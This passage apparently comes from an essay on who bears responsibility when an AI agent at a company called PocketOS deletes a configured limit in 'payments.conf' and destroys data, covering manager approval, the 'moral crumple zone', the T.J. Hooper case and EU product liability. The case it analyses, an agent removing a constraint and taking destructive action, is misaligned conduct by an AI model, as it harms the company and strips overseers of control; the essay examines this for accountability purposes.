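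Inside the company, the manager is accountable for the decision if she had a fair chance to make it well. That requires a request that listed the searches the agent had made and what remained unknown. If the request left out the uncertainty, or was her sixtieth that day, most of the fault lies with whoever designed the process. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position, who is blamed for a system she barely controlled. Naming an owner for every constraint can put people in this position unless each owner also has the time and the power to refuse.

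If the rules let the agent delete the limit without asking, the person who put `payments.conf` in the lenient grade should be accountable for the deletion. This is another reason to have people assign the grades, since the record then shows who judged the risk to be small.

Following a list of required practices also shouldn't automatically excuse the company from liability. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A retailer that follows every published norm for agents but keeps no backups could be held liable on similar grounds.

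The model's developer may also bear some responsibility, particularly if it advertised a safeguard that didn't work. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, people can claim compensation for damage from defective software, including the destruction of data. But only individuals can claim, and not for data used for professional purposes. A company in PocketOS's position would have to rely on its contracts, which usually limit what a software supplier has to pay.
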